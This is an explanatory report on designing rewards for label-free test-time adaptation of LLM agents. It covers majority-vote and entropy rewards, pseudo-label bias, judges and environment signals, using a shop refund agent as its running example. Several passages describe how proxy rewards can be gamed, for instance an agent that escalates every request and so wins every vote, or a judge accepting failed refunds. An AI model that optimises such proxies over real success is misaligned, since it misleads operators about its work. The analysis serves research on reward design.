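# Reward design for test-time adaptation of LLM agents without labels

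## What does it mean for an agent to learn in deployment without labels?

A large language model (LLM) agent works on a task in several steps, acting through tools or an interface and using the result of each action to choose the next. Companies run such agents on code repositories, databases and customer-service desks, where related tasks keep arriving, so an agent that learned from earlier tasks could do better on later ones. To learn, it needs some signal of which attempts went well, but in deployment there is usually nobody to give one. Reward design for test-time adaptation is the search for a usable substitute for that signal.

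### A refund request

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's service agent to refund a kettle. The agent verifies her identity, looks up the order, reads the shop's refund policy and checks whether the order is eligible. It then either issues the refund or escalates the case to a human colleague, and sends a reply. The shop gives refunds within thirty days of delivery and requires a person to review later requests. The kettle arrived 34 days ago, so the agent should escalate. An agent that mistakes the order's "last updated" date for the delivery date will issue the refund instead and send an equally well-written reply.

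*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of conversations like this one, in which a language model plays the customer. The retail agent has to locate the customer's account by email, or by name and zip code, even if she volunteers her user ID. It may process a return only for an order with the status "delivered", and it needs her explicit yes before it changes anything. The tools enforce some of the rules and leave others to the agent. For example, the airline booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters, whatever the passenger's allowance. A successful tool call is therefore weak evidence that the agent followed the rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the typical failures in this kind of work as wrong information, broken policies, unfinished transactions and misread intent.

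A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, from the request through every action and observation to the final reply. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt, and several rollouts of the same task form a *group*. Rollouts differ because the model samples its words, so the agent may read the delivery date correctly in one rollout and misread it in another.

"Policy" has two meanings here. The refund policy is the shop's set of rules, while the agent's *policy*, in the reinforcement learning sense, is its current way of choosing actions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model's weights plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, which many researchers call a *harness*. The weights and harness together determine the policy. The paper counts a change as self-improvement only if it outlasts the task. This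 excludes what the agent picks up within one conversation, such as the kettle's order number, because it normally disappears when the conversation ends.

### What the reward does in the weights, the memory and the harness

*Test-time adaptation* means changing an agent during deployment, using only the tasks it meets there. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) gives it three properties. First, the result of each task counts toward the agent's score, and what happened can inform its work on later tasks. Second, the agent keeps whatever it has accumulated from one task to the next. Third, the agent learns only from its own attempts and the environment's feedback, without demonstrations or a stronger teacher. The third property excludes some agents that also lack labels, such as one that learns from a stronger model's grades of its runs.

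Adaptation can change the model's weights, the experience the agent carries in its context, or the program around the model. (Memory belongs to the harness in the scheme of Ren and colleagues, but the reward does a different job there, so it helps to keep memory apart.)

When an agent learns by updating its weights, the reward can scale the gradient. A training step then makes the actions in high-reward rollouts more probable and those in low-reward rollouts less probable, by an amount that depends on the score. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this on reasoning questions with a *majority-vote reward*, given to each rollout whose final answer matches the most frequent answer in its group. That answer serves as a *pseudo-label*, which the system produces and then treats as correct. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) covers image models that similarly adapt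 to unlabelled pictures, using pseudo-labels or entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. A reward can also filter the training data. In the training variant of *S³Gym* (2026), a benchmark of text games, the procedure uses high-scoring actions as training examples and drops or corrects low-scoring ones.

**Memory and context.** The weights stay fixed, and the reward determines which experiences the agent stores and in what form. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), tasks arrive one at a time without correct answers. After each task, a language model labels the trajectory a success or a failure. The agent stores reusable strategies from successes and pitfalls to avoid from failures, then retrieves the most relevant notes when a similar task comes up. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) gives the prompt wording for one implementation. The judging model receives the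 request and the trajectory, and is instructed to say whether the agent completed the task by answering "success" or "failure" with a short rationale. The agent's memory is then written using one of two fixed prompts, depending on that label. If the model wrongly labels the kettle case a success, the agent may store "use the last-updated date to check eligibility" as a strategy to reuse.

A simpler version, from Mirtaheri and colleagues, replays past attempts whole. One of its two admission rules keeps the highest-reward attempt from every round, even if it failed, and the other keeps only successes. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious version, in which a new lesson can guide the next step of the same task but must be shown to help before the agent reuses it in later tasks.

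When an agent learns by changing its harness, the reward decides which version of the program is kept. *TTHE* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts each batch of unlabelled tasks with the current harness, has a language model write several series of revisions, runs them all, and has a judge pick one. The chosen version supplies the answers for that batch and is the starting point for the next. For the refund agent, a revision might be a few lines of code that compute the days since delivery and block the refund tool if more than thirty have passed. The judge reads the candidates' code and execution traces along with partial checks, such as whether an output runs at all or whether a description reconstructed from the output matches the original request, rather than maximising a single score.

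The routes differ in the resources they need and in how easily an operator can undo a mistake. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower but more stable, and scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse. A weight update that helps one task can also hurt others. Stored experience works on the next task without any training, as Mirtaheri and colleagues point out, but it takes up limited room in the context.

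### How a group of rewards becomes a training signal

Much of the work on the weight route uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second model to predict how much reward to expect, and compare each outcome with that prediction. GRPO dispenses with the second model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same task, scores each one, and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The *advantage* of rollout i is

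Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. Limits on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep training stable.

Suppose the agent runs the kettle request four times, escalates correctly in three runs and refunds in one. With correct rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each escalation gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the mistaken refund gets −1.73. Now suppose the grader rewards customer satisfaction instead, and the rewards become 0, 0, 0 and 1. Each correct run then gets −0.58 and the mistake gets +1.73. The formula includes no check on whether the rewards are correct, and when the grader wrongly favours a single rollout, that rollout gets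 the largest advantage in the group.

If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the size of the group and on how much its rewards vary. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Some versions, including the one Mirtaheri and colleagues use, leave out the division.

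Training on an agent's rollouts adds two complications. First, when the reward covers only the outcome, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token the model wrote, so in a failed run it penalizes a flawless identity check as much as the misread date. Working out which steps caused the result is the problem of *credit assignment*. Second, a group needs several attempts at one task, all from the same starting point, which isn't possible in a live shop because the first refund changes the order. Benchmarks solve this by opening a fresh session for every attempt. A deployed agent would need a sandbox, a copy of the shop's systems in which its actions have no real effect.

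### Why labels are missing

A *ground-truth label* is a correct answer, or a verified mark of success, that comes from outside the learning system. Deployed agents seldom have such labels because they take so much work to produce. For each task in their benchmark, Yao and colleagues wrote instructions to the simulated customer that were meant to allow only one correct final state of the database. They ran trial conversations, read the records and reworded the instructions until they found no ambiguity left, then ran each retail task more than forty times as a check. Even so, according to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same type, no agent can solve some of the revised tasks, and others have no single right outcome.

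A request that came in a minute ago has no label, because the task is new and nobody has written down its correct outcome. Zuo and colleagues point out that unlabelled reasoning problems also keep appearing, and that annotating them at scale becomes impractical.

Evidence of success may also appear late, or somewhere other than in the transcript. Under the retail rules of Yao and colleagues, the refund for a cancelled order takes five to seven business days unless it goes to a gift card, so the conversation ends before the refund arrives. The customer may write again, or an auditor may object to the refund next quarter, but the agent's record includes neither event.

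Checking an agent's work also takes a lot of effort. Yao and colleagues observe that evaluating real-world agents often requires end users to judge whether the request was resolved and domain experts to judge whether the agent followed the rules. *S³Gym* describes the same gap for engineers who install agents at companies, where the feedback signal "may be absent or unreliable" and someone has to build tests, judges or other checks before anyone can tell whether the system is improving.

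### Three settings that go by one name

Papers on test-time learning often group quite different situations together. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026), for instance, lists a model's agreement with itself, its assessment of its own work, and external feedback as signals that need no ground-truth labels. Which of these signals is available matters a good deal to someone deploying an agent.

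With no labels at all, the learning system has only the tasks, its own attempts and whatever the tools return. Zuo et al. and Ouyang et al. work in this setting and use labels only to measure the results afterwards. In *S³Gym*, the environment computes a true reward for every step but withholds it from the agent, which has to rely on the scores it gives itself.

With **a few labels for calibration**, people grade a small sample that the system uses to tune the reward, not as its main source of learning. The shop's staff might grade fifty old refund cases and choose the judge's instructions, or its pass mark, to fit them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses a related design. It puts a one-shot step before majority-vote training, because a model that understands too little of a task may produce no answers worth voting on. If the one example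 comes with its correct answer, the method is lightly labelled, even if the training that follows uses no labels.

When **the environment provides a score**, the agent learns whether it succeeded without anyone grading the run. After every attempt, the agents of Mirtaheri and colleagues receive a reward between 0 and 1, a success mark and text feedback, such as how many tests passed. This scoring needs no human work during deployment only because somebody wrote the tests beforehand. The signal is also much stronger than in the other settings, since the agent learns from the same grader that is used to evaluate it. The system of Nie and colleagues falls between this setting and the others, because it may run public tests when a task includes them but has no access to the hidden tests or reference answers.

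Studies also differ in whether they score the agent before or after it learns from a task, which affects what a reported gain means. Mirtaheri and colleagues score each task before the agent has learned anything from it, so any gain must come from earlier tasks. Nie and colleagues score each batch after adapting to it, and Zuo and colleagues train on a benchmark's unlabelled questions and then test on the same questions.

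### True success, proxy reward and two errors

*True success* means the agent did the task properly: it identified the right customer, made the right decision under the refund policy, changed the database correctly, and replied honestly. The agent cannot observe true success, so it learns from a score called a *proxy reward* instead. Even a careful benchmark only approximates true success. Yao and colleagues compare the final database with the annotated one and check that the replies contain the required information, but they acknowledge that a run could pass even if the agent processed a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

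When the proxy and the true outcome are both yes or no, the proxy can be wrong in two ways. A *false acceptance* is a failed trajectory graded as a success, such as the late kettle refund with its friendly reply. A *false rejection* is a successful trajectory graded as a failure, such as when the agent correctly escalates but the grader fails it because the customer complains.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous because papers disagree on what counts as positive. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a false positive is a failed run that the judge called successful. Nie and colleagues treat their check as an error detector, so a false alarm there is the opposite mistake, a correct outcome flagged as wrong. *S³Gym* uses "over-confidence" and "under-confidence", and applies them to single steps. From here on, this report uses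 "false acceptance" for judging a failure to be a success and "false rejection" for judging a success to be a failure.

Percentages need the same care, because the same mistakes give different rates depending on the denominator. Suppose 60 of 100 refund conversations truly succeeded, and a judge accepts 54 of the successes and 10 of the 40 failures. The judge accepts 25% of the failures, but failures make up about 16% of the conversations it accepts. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* reports this second kind of figure, since it describes what ends up in memory. The accepted failures are 10% of all conversations, which is the way *S³Gym* counts over-confident steps.

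### Where a proxy reward can come from

The candidates differ mainly in what they read. A *trajectory judge* is a language model that grades a whole trajectory. If the model that acted also does the grading, this is *self-evaluation*, whether in the same context or a fresh one; a different model is an *external judge*. A *grounded evaluator* checks the state of the world rather than relying on the agent's record, for example by opening the order database to see whether a refund exists. A *rubric* splits the verdict into separately scored criteria, such as "verified the customer's identity" and "used the delivery date".

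| Source of reward | What it reads | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a group (majority vote) | Final answers of several rollouts of one task | Many rollouts per task, but no grader |
| Environment, including grounded evaluators | Database state, test results, measurements, error messages | Building and maintaining the checks, and access to the systems |
| Users | Replies, corrections, complaints, repeat contacts | Waiting for reactions that may never come |
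| Self-evaluation | The whole trajectory | A further call to the agent's own model |
| External judge | The whole trajectory | Calls to a second model, which must be allowed to see the data |
| Rubric | The trajectory, one criterion at a time | Writing the criteria, then a check for each |
| Step scores | Each action and what led up to it | A judgment for every step, or extra rollouts to test its effect |

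## When can a model's agreement with itself serve as the reward?

Agreement is the easiest of these rewards to set up, because it needs no grader or database access. When a model answers a question many times, its most frequent answer tends to be right more often than a single attempt. Researchers used this to choose answers before they used it for training. Zuo and colleagues made agreement a training reward in April 2025 with TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning). Nearly all the evidence discussed here comes from models answering maths, science and logic questions with one short answer each, so only part of it carries over to agents.

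### How a vote becomes a reward

TTRL repeats five steps for each unlabelled question:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ.
2. A short program extracts the final answer from each solution.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. Every solution whose answer matches the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and every other solution gets 0.
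5. GRPO updates the weights on 32 of the 64 solutions, which saves computing time.

If âᵢ is the answer in rollout i and ã is the pseudo-label, the reward is

rᵢ = 1 if âᵢ = ã, and 0 otherwise.

The updated model votes again on the next pass over the questions, so the pseudo-labels can change as the model does. This helps to explain how a model can outperform its initial majority vote, which it should never do if it only learned to copy that vote. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model for maths, on problems from the AMC competition, its average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the initial majority vote over 16 answers.

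The paper's best-known result is for the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where single-attempt accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, and the learning curve was close to that of a model trained on the same questions with the true answers. But the same model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mistral-Nemo's fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME. These are older results for small models, but they convinced many researchers that a model's own votes could replace labels.

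The method works on AIME even though the vote there is usually wrong. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 because it differs from the wrong pseudo-label. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 34, and of ten rollouts, two end in 12, one ends in 34, and the other seven end in seven different numbers. The vote picks 12, which is wrong, but the seven scattered answers are also wrong and get 0, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were.

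That 92% makes the reward look better than it is. A correct pseudo-label makes every reward in its group correct, so all the errors fall on the 63% of problems with a wrong one. On those problems, every reward of 1 is wrong. In the example, GRPO gives each rollout that ended in 12 an advantage of +2 and every other rollout −0.5, including the one correct solution. The update has some value because it pushes the model away from seven wrong answers, but it pushes hardest towards another wrong answer.

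Lucky hits also depend on wrong answers being scattered. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, and the base model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions. GPQA is multiple choice with four options, so wrong answers can be spread across only three. This may be one reason the GPQA results of the six models in the main comparison changed by only −1.4 to +4.9 points, while their MATH-500 results rose by 7 to 40 points.

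### Rewarding certainty instead of votes

A program can count votes only if it can tell when two answers are the same. A related family of rewards avoids this by looking at the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Entropy* measures how spread out those probabilities are:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

If the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, the entropy is about 0.33, compared with about 0.69 if each gets 50%. RENT averages the entropy over the whole response and rewards low values, so a response scores best when the model's probabilities were, on average, concentrated on few tokens. INTUITOR uses *self-certainty*, which measures how far the probabilities are from an even spread over all tokens.

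Neither measure depends on whether the answer is correct. A model that confidently applies the wrong formula gets a high reward, and the update makes it more confident. Majority voting has the same bias, since it rewards the answer the model already prefers. Unlike the two measures, voting depends only on the final answers, not the wording, so several different derivations can support one pseudo-label.

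Rewarding a model's certainty can work about as well as rewarding agreement with its majority vote when the model knows the subject. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with several rewards and tested each version on MATH-500. The score rose from 40.8% to 70.8% with an entropy reward, which favours certainty, 69.4% with majority votes and 71.0% with the true answers.

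It is also more fragile. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared the methods on five models and six benchmarks. RENT collapsed before the end of training in 11 of the 30 combinations, and TTRL in 3. The paper scores the final version of each model rather than its best, which penalizes methods that improve early and then get worse. This is the right choice for deployment, because an operator without labels cannot see when to stop. There is less evidence on self-certainty. In *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026), INTUITOR raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 7.7% to 12.0% on AIME 2024, while majority voting raised it to 15.8%.

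### Why more votes can make a wrong answer more certain

Wang and colleagues show that only one kind of error in the vote is noise that a larger group would average out.

The *population majority* is the answer the model would give most often if it were sampled endlessly on one question. If that answer is wrong, the vote has *population-majority bias*. A real group contains only a few dozen rollouts, so its majority can also differ from the population majority by chance, which Wang and colleagues call *finite-rollout variation*.

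They work out the simplest case, a question with two possible answers and an odd number m of independent rollouts. Let ρ be the chance that a single rollout is correct, and define three quantities:

- B is 1 if the population majority is wrong (ρ below one half) and 0 if it is right.
- V is the chance that the majority of the m rollouts differs from the population majority.
- U is the chance that the pseudo-label is wrong.

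These are related exactly by

U = (1 − B)·V + B·(1 − V)

If the population majority is right, B is 0 and the formula reduces to U = V, so only bad luck produces a wrong pseudo-label. If the population majority is wrong, B is 1 and U = 1 − V, so only luck produces a correct one. Luck runs out quickly as the group grows, because

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

The table gives the chance of a *correct* majority, from the binomial distribution.

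| Chance that one rollout is correct | 5 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 51% | 52% | 54% | 58% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

In the top row, extra votes do what one would hope. In the bottom row they remove the remaining chance of a correct pseudo-label, and going from 5 votes to 101 turns a reward that is wrong about two times in three into one that is nearly always wrong. The middle row is a reminder that near an even split even a hundred votes settle little. (The exponential bound is loose. For 101 votes and a 60% chance it allows an error of up to 13%, when the true figure is about 2%.)

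As the number of rollouts grows, the share of wrong pseudo-labels across a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions that the model gets wrong more often than right, and more rollouts can't bring it lower. The system generally can't identify those questions, because ten identical answers look the same whether they are right or wrong.

Real questions usually have more than two possible answers, so the correct answer can win with less than half of the votes, as long as it gets more than any single wrong answer. A correct answer with 30% of the votes wins if the other votes are scattered across many wrong answers, but one with 45% loses if half the rollouts make the same mistake.

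Both kinds of error appear in training. When Wang and colleagues raised the group size from 16 to 32 and 64 on AMC problems, the pseudo-labels fluctuated less and accuracy improved more steadily. On AIME 2025, the pseudo-labels of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct were almost all wrong from the start. The share of rollouts that agreed with the majority still climbed towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero, so an operator watching only agreement would have thought the run was going well.

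### It works on tasks that the model half knows already

This analysis predicts that majority voting will help on tasks where the model already gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer. Wu and colleagues tested a similar prediction by running TTRL on tasks that fit the model well and tasks that fit it poorly. They measured fit by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

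| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 40.8% → 62.1% | 32.5% → 41.2% |
| Operation (puzzles from the KOR-Bench test) | 27.2% → 55.6% | 60.4% → 83.6% |
| SynLogic (synthetic logic puzzles) | 1.5% → 1.8% | 0.8% → 0.8% |

The SynLogic row makes sense because nearly every pseudo-label for those puzzles was wrong. Before training, the majority vote over 16 answers from Qwen2.5-7B was correct on 54.2% of the MATH-500 problems but only 2.2% of the SynLogic puzzles.

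The model could learn the puzzles through reinforcement learning, but it needed a reward that contained information it didn't already have. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the same model on easier SynLogic puzzles with the true answers, and it reached 42.6% on the test puzzles. With majority votes instead, it reached 2.8%. On BBH, a broader set of reasoning tasks, the model trained on true answers rose from 45.2% to 62.7%, while the vote-trained model dropped to 33.6%.

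Another possible explanation for the successes is that the model had seen the test questions before. Wu and colleagues checked this by showing Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each question and asking for the rest. It reproduced the ending word for word for 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems, which suggests it may have seen them, but never for the Operation puzzles. TTRL raised the score on those puzzles too, so leaked questions cannot fully explain the successes.

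I would still be careful about crediting the vote with all of the gain. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose from 40.8% to 57.5%. Majority votes added another 12 points. On the Operation puzzles, random rewards brought the model to 53.6%, majority votes to 56.4%, and rewards for *incorrect* answers to 60.8%. Much of the apparent learning on these puzzles can't have come from the content of the reward. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* similarly finds that some test-time gains reflect familiarity with the format of the task. Tests of a new label-free reward should therefore include a random reward for comparison.

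### How correct minority answers disappear

A rising average can also hide problems on which the model gets worse. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem separately while training three models with TTRL. Across two benchmarks, the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems before training, and mostly became more consistent on them. On 21.6% of the problems, they started out with the right answer but got worse during training. They learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch.

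The damage happens early in training. Lin and colleagues looked at the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong. At the start, the correct answer won the vote on these problems nearly 58% of the time. By the last third of training, it almost never won. In between, right and wrong answers compete, and the pseudo-label for a problem may change from one step to the next. The correct answer still appears in 41.1% of the samples during this period, but in only 3.3% once the pseudo-label stops changing.

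When a wrong answer wins a vote, every correct rollout in that group gets a reward of 0 and becomes less likely, so the wrong answer starts the next vote with a larger share. GRPO can only reinforce answers the model samples. Once the correct answer no longer appears in a group of 64 rollouts, GRPO can't reinforce it, even with a corrected reward. Lin and colleagues found that problems rarely recovered.

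They propose the *flip rate*, the fraction of recent steps in which a problem's pseudo-label changed, as an early warning. It needs no labels, and it peaks and then falls before test accuracy drops. But pseudo-labels also stop changing when the model settles on the right answer, so a falling flip rate shows that the model is settling on an answer, but not whether that answer is correct.

The size of the damage is uncertain. Lin and colleagues count 53.8% of MATH-500 problems as degraded for the Llama model, and report that accuracy on such problems fell by an average of 63 points. Together, these figures imply that overall accuracy fell by more than 30 points, with almost no newly learned problems to offset the loss. But the reported score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so the per-problem counts and the benchmark scores presumably come from different measurements. Wang and colleagues tracked the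 same model as it adapted on the same benchmark and found that it kept about 90% of the problems its initial majority got right. The loss was also much smaller in stronger models, at 13.8% of problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The mechanism is convincing, and it seems to do the most harm to weak models on hard problems, but I would not rely on the exact percentages.

### Which remedy fixes which fault

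Wang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and several other groups have tried to fix the majority-vote reward. DARE, by Du and colleagues, bases the reward on all the answers in a group. T³RL, from *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), gives extra votes to solutions that pass a check by a computer program. These methods address different faults, and only some can overturn a wrong majority.

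| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Accuracy with TTRL → with the remedy | Can it correct a confident wrong majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious updates after a split vote (Wang and colleagues) | Chance variation in a finite group | 46.0% → 64.7% (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, maths questions of MMLU-Pro) | No |
| TTRL-Guard (Lin and colleagues) | Correct minority answers dying out | 15.6% → 24.1% (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025) | No, but it may slow the lock-in |
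| DARE (Du and colleagues) | The vote discards all answers but one | 15.8% → 19.8% (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024) | Only if the model is less certain of the wrong answer |
| T³RL (Liao and colleagues) | A popular wrong answer | 15.8% → 20.8% (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024) | Yes, if the check separates right from wrong |

Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the gains of DARE and T³RL there equal between one and two problems. The gains are smaller on larger sets. With the same model on MATH-500, DARE scored 0.6 points higher than TTRL and T³RL scored 1.6 points higher than TTRL, and Liao and colleagues report a standard deviation of more than 3 points between runs.

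**Cautious updates.** Wang and colleagues train on pairs of rollouts, one that matches the pseudo-label and one that doesn't. When the vote is split, their method puts more weight on pairs that the model already ranks in the chosen order, which keeps the update small. This makes sense if a split vote means that the pseudo-label might be different next time. It doesn't protect against a wrong answer that gets 90% of the votes, because the method treats a large majority as reliable and restrains the update less. A second component stores the rollouts the first time a group is unanimous and pulls the model back towards them if a later majority disagrees, which preserves unanimous mistakes as well as correct answers.

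The method matched or beat the best competing one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. In two of those 24, both on AIME 2025, every method collapsed, including this one. The largest gain in the table is real, but it is partly due to TTRL having lowered the model's score there from 53.6% to 46.0%.

**TTRL-Guard** intervenes while the pseudo-label is still changing. It scales down the reward on unstable problems and gives a small reward to any runner-up with at least a quarter of the votes. If the model later settles on one answer after a period of competition, the method skips some of the updates on that problem. None of this requires knowing which answer is right, so the rewarded runner-up may be a second wrong answer. If one wrong answer dominates from the first step, the method has no competition to detect, although it does reduce the reward slightly when an answer has never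 had a challenger. Lin and colleagues find the approach most useful where the model starts with 30% to 70% accuracy.

**DARE** replaces the yes-or-no reward with a graded one. Each answer gets a score in proportion to its number of votes n divided by the average entropy u of the rollouts that reached it:

score(a) = (nₐ / uₐ) / Σ (n / u), summed over all answers in the group

Du and colleagues add a bonus for rare answers with low entropy and drop answers with very low scores. In their illustration, a correct answer gets 4 votes and a wrong one gets 7. The correct answer receives a base reward of 0.24, whereas majority voting gives it 0.

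This change can leave the advantages the same, because GRPO compares each reward with the group average. Suppose ten rollouts give two answers, six wrong and four correct, all with the same entropy. Majority voting gives rewards of 1 and 0, which produce advantages of +0.82 for the wrong answer and −1.22 for the correct one. DARE's base rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 normalize to the same advantages, as would any two different rewards with the larger one on the wrong answer. The bonus narrows the gap but cannot reverse it while the entropies are equal. With the base reward alone, the correct answer gets a higher reward than the wrong one only if its rollouts have less than two thirds of the entropy of the wrong answer's rollouts.

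With three or more answers, the graded reward makes a difference because a strong runner-up can end up above the average. Du and colleagues also observed that correct minority answers often have low entropy, as DARE requires. However, their argument assumes that more probable answers are more often correct, which is false when the model confidently favours a wrong answer.

**T³RL** also uses evidence from outside the model's own preferences. A verifier language model turns each solution into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the output equals the solution's final answer, the solution counts as verified and gets ω votes instead of one. The rest of the procedure is the same as in TTRL.

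Suppose 40 of 100 rollouts are correct, the other 60 share the same wrong answer, and each rollout that passes the check counts as ω = 5 votes instead of one. If 28 correct rollouts and 12 wrong ones pass, the correct answer gets 12 + 28 × 5 = 152 votes and the wrong one gets 48 + 12 × 5 = 108, so the reward favors the correct answer. If 30 wrong rollouts pass instead of 12, the wrong answer gets 30 + 30 × 5 = 180 votes and still wins. However large ω is, the check can overturn a 60–40 majority only if it passes correct rollouts at more than 1.5 times the rate of wrong ones.

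The check therefore has to catch the mistakes the model makes. Running code exposes arithmetic slips well, but it helps much less when the model misreads the question and the verifier's program copies the misreading, because the program then correctly computes the wrong quantity. Liao and colleagues find that on harder benchmarks, majorities are wrong more often and their method gains more over TTRL. Within MATH-500, the gain is 0.2 points on the easiest level and 2 points on the hardest. They also tried the idea on logic puzzles, using a symbolic solver instead of Python.

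T³RL still needs no labelled answers, but it does not rely on agreement alone. The model's answers and probabilities are not enough to distinguish a confident wrong majority from a correct one, so the reward also needs evidence from a tool, the environment or a few labelled cases used to recalibrate it.

### Why voting carries over poorly to agents

Zuo and colleagues list agent tasks as future work, and the refund agent shows why extending TTRL to them is a large step. TTRL's second step extracts a final answer from each run and compares it with the others, but the refund agent ends with a message to the customer. Four runs may all escalate the case correctly and end with differently worded messages. If the program compares the text, each message gets one vote and the tie-breaking rule determines the winner. In the published TTRL pseudo-code, the first run would win. GRPO would then reinforce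 that run and penalize the other three, which are just as good.

An obvious fix is to vote on something easier to compare, such as whether the agent issued the refund or escalated. This gives clean votes, but it recreates the two-answer case, in which lucky hits disappear because a wrong pseudo-label makes every reward in the group wrong. With a thousand possible answers, many rewards would still be correct. Runs that read the same confusing record are also likely to make the same mistake. If the layout of the order page leads the agent to mistake the "last updated" date for the delivery date in 60% of its runs, a majority vote over 101 runs will favour the improper refund about 98% of the time.

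One could instead compare the final state of the database, as *τ-bench* does when it grades a run against an annotated outcome. A vote over final states would be an improvement because it would ignore differences in wording. But, like the benchmark's check, it would miss a skipped step that doesn't change the database, such as the identity check. It would also treat runs as different when they differ only in a free-text note, unless somebody decided beforehand which fields matter.

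Rewarding agreement is also a problem in service conversations because, unlike in maths, the rollouts don't all answer the same question. The customer reacts to what the agent writes, so she may accept an exchange in one run and insist on a refund in another. Both final states can be right, but a reward based on agreement would penalise the less common one.

Voting also needs many attempts at each problem. On the AIME problems, Wang and colleagues made 240 passes with 32 rollouts per problem, or 7,680 attempts at each one. For a text question, this takes only computing time. The refund agent would have to make its attempts in a sandbox, because each one changes the customer's order. The sandbox would also need a simulated customer, so the agent would be adapting partly to the simulation.

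Certainty-based rewards avoid the comparison, since the entropy of any text the agent writes can be computed from a single run. But low entropy only means that the agent was confident in what it wrote. An agent that confidently uses the wrong date would score well. So would one that stopped checking orders and escalated every request. That agent would also win every vote because its runs would all agree, yet it would be nearly useless. Similarly, the model on AIME 2025 agreed with itself more as its accuracy fell to zero.

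Voting can still help with small parts of an agent's work that have one short answer and no side effects. The refund agent could read the delivery date from the order record several times and compare the results before it issues a refund. This would catch an occasional misreading, but not one the agent makes every time. To catch a repeated error, the agent needs information from the shop's systems or its customers.

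## What reward can the environment and the users supply?

When the refund agent acts, the shop's order database returns a record or an error, the payment service accepts or declines a transfer, and the customer replies or doesn't. None of these responses shows whether the whole run succeeded, but they give the model information it didn't already have, which a majority vote over its own answers cannot do. How useful each response is as a reward depends on what it proves.

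### What a successful execution proves

When the agent issues the late kettle refund, the payment service returns a success code. The code proves that money moved to the customer's card, but not that the shop owed it to her, because the payment service has no access to the delivery date. Other execution signals have similar gaps.

| Signal | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call without an error | The tool accepted the input | Whether the agent should have made the call |
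| Code that compiles | The code is well formed | Whether its refund rule matches the shop's |
| A test the agent wrote | The code does what the agent expected | Whether the agent misread the date in the test as well |
| A test the shop's engineers wrote | The code meets one real requirement | Every requirement without a test |
| The state of the database | A refund exists for this order and amount | Whether the policy allowed it and the customer agreed to it |

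A failed check can be stronger evidence than a passed one. Nie and colleagues call a check *sound for rejection* if every outcome it flags is wrong. A test qualifies if every correct solution passes it. Many other warning signs don't qualify. A correct database query may return no rows because no records match, and an agent may hit an error partway through, recover and finish the task correctly.

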